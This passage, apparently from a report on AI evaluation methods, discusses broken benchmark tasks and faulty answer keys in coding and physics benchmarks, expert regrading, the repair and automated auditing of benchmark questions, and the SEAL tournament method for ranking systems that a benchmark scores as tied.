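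OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent unsolvable. Yet the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks rejected all correct work, no model could honestly score above about 70 percent, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. In 9.4 percent of the tasks, the fault engineers reported most often was tests that checked too little, which lets incomplete fixes pass. The same benchmark can therefore reject correct work on some tasks and accept incomplete work on others, so the number of broken tasks isn't enough to determine the highest possible score.

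### When the system corrects the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) consists of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, graded automatically on the final answer. One problem, which Tabarrok (2026) reprints in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, requires finding, among other things, the central charge, a number that characterizes a critical theory. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, but some of those answers were at first marked wrong.

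Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, reports that when researchers showed Astra the human answers, the model firmly rejected them as wrong. Several of the physicists who had written the problems then checked their work and found small errors. Each question is worth two points, so three faulty reference answers would have lowered the score from 98 to 92 percent, and readers would have attributed the drop to the difficulty of physics. Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, doesn't plan a second edition. According to Huxiu, the people who write such problems now limit what the tests can measure.

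The physicists could settle these disputes because they had written the problems and could redo the calculations. An older benchmark may have nobody available to do this. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had physicists regrade answers on existing benchmarks, and traced most of the "incorrect" verdicts they examined to problems with the grader, the reference answer or the question.

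| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, original score | After expert regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed-matter theory) | 61.0% | 87.2% |

Sous (2026) points out in *Is Physics Dead?* that the original scores suggested the model got about half of graduate-level physics wrong. If the regrading kept the same questions, about 60 percent of its apparent failures in Humanity's Last Exam physics were not the model's mistakes.

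Ansari and colleagues describe the leading benchmarks as nearly saturated. The corrected scores make that plausible, especially on CMT-Benchmark, but one system's score isn't enough to establish it without regrading the other leading systems in the same way. A score of 78.7 percent also leaves room for real differences between systems.

### Rereading the remaining failures

When a system scores above 90 percent, the judge has marked few enough answers wrong that people can check them all. In the example at the start of this section, the judge rejected 77 answers from one system and 59 from the other. Regrading those 136 answers, 7 percent of the total, would remove all the false rejections and give scores of about 97.2 and 99.1 percent. The gap would then be 3.1 standard errors, almost as large as with a perfect grader.

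This works because the judge had few wrong answers to accept. It would not find the lenient judge's errors, which were all among the answers that judge accepted. Of those answers, 13 percent were wrong for the weaker system and 6 percent for the stronger. To find these errors, people also have to check a sample of accepted answers. A random sample of 100 accepted answers from the weaker system should contain about 13 wrong ones.

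Checking only failures also biases the results upward, since a correction can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. This is unfair if only some systems are rechecked. A developer that rechecks its own model's 59 rejected answers, but not a competitor's 77, could gain almost five points just by correcting the judge's mistakes. Regraders should therefore check answers from every system on the leaderboard, without knowing which system wrote which answer.

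### Repairing the questions

Auditing failures usually reveals faulty questions as well as faulty grades. Developers can correct the reference answer, add the missing information or drop the question, and then rescore every system on the new version.

Repairing a benchmark may reveal that it is saturated. Suppose a system scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified without passing any of the 82 flawed tasks. Its score on the other 418 would be about 97 percent. The figure would be lower for a system that had passed some of the flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have done. A high score on the repaired version would show that most of the apparent room for improvement had come from broken tests.

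Auditors who look only at questions that systems fail, and drop every one that seems doubtful, can remove hard but fair questions and create the saturation they report. Repairing a question is safer than deleting it, and auditors should also check some of the questions that systems pass by the same standard.

Software can help find the faults. Truong and colleagues flag a question when success on it doesn't correlate with success on the others, for instance when strong models fail it and weak ones pass. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84 percent of them. The method needs results from a varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can miss a question that every model passes only because the grader is too lenient.

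Language models can also inspect the questions directly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the model reported major problems in 25.7 percent of them. The paper also tested the method with an earlier Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes. Under strict matching, the audit found 14 of 21 known problems, and 58 percent of its findings matched a known problem. Some of the unmatched findings were real problems that the maintainers had missed, but the 25.7 percent figure is still best read as a rough estimate.

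Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent. This would happen if the tasks were broken, but also if the auditor tended to flag difficult ones, so people need to confirm the findings before anyone deletes a task. OpenAI had engineers check the 286 tasks that an automatic filter flagged on SWE-Bench Pro, and they judged 249 of them broken. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count omits any broken tasks the filter missed.

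### Ranking tied systems again

If a repaired benchmark really is saturated, its developers can write harder questions or try to get more information from the old ones. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, ranking systems by the quality of their stored answers even when the benchmark gives those answers the same grade.

They took eight closely matched systems on each of four benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval. For each task, they ran a knockout tournament. A judge first sorts the eight answers into rough tiers so that the likely favorites don't meet early. It then compares the answers in pairs, using fixed principles and a checklist. Between rounds, another model call makes the checklist more specific to expose differences between the remaining answers. The final ranking combines the results across tasks.

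SEAL uses about 12 model calls per task, while comparing every pair takes 28. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from the full set of comparisons, and on each of the four benchmarks, both methods ranked the same system first. In four repeated runs on HumanEval, the average correlation between rankings was 0.97.

These results show that SEAL is a good shortcut to the full set of comparisons, but those comparisons also come from a language-model judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wider spread of scores doesn't make a ranking valid. A knockout produces a winner even if all eight systems are equally good. As with any judge, repeatable results don't rule out bias.

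The ranking may also measure something other than accuracy. If two systems both answer "7" to the popsicle question, the judge can only rank them by their explanations. On GSM8K, the full pairwise ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the original scores. The judge evidently rewarded something those scores didn't capture, and without human labels nobody can tell whether it was better reasoning or a more pleasing style.

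SEAL is more promising when the original grading missed real errors. One HumanEval task requires a function that recognizes integers, but its tests don't check every detail of the specification. SEAL added a checklist item on whether the code rejects 3.0, which is a whole number but not stored as an integer. This is a matter of correctness that a program can check. Developers could turn such checklist items into new tests, run them on every system's code and get a finer ranking that doesn't depend on the judge's preferences.
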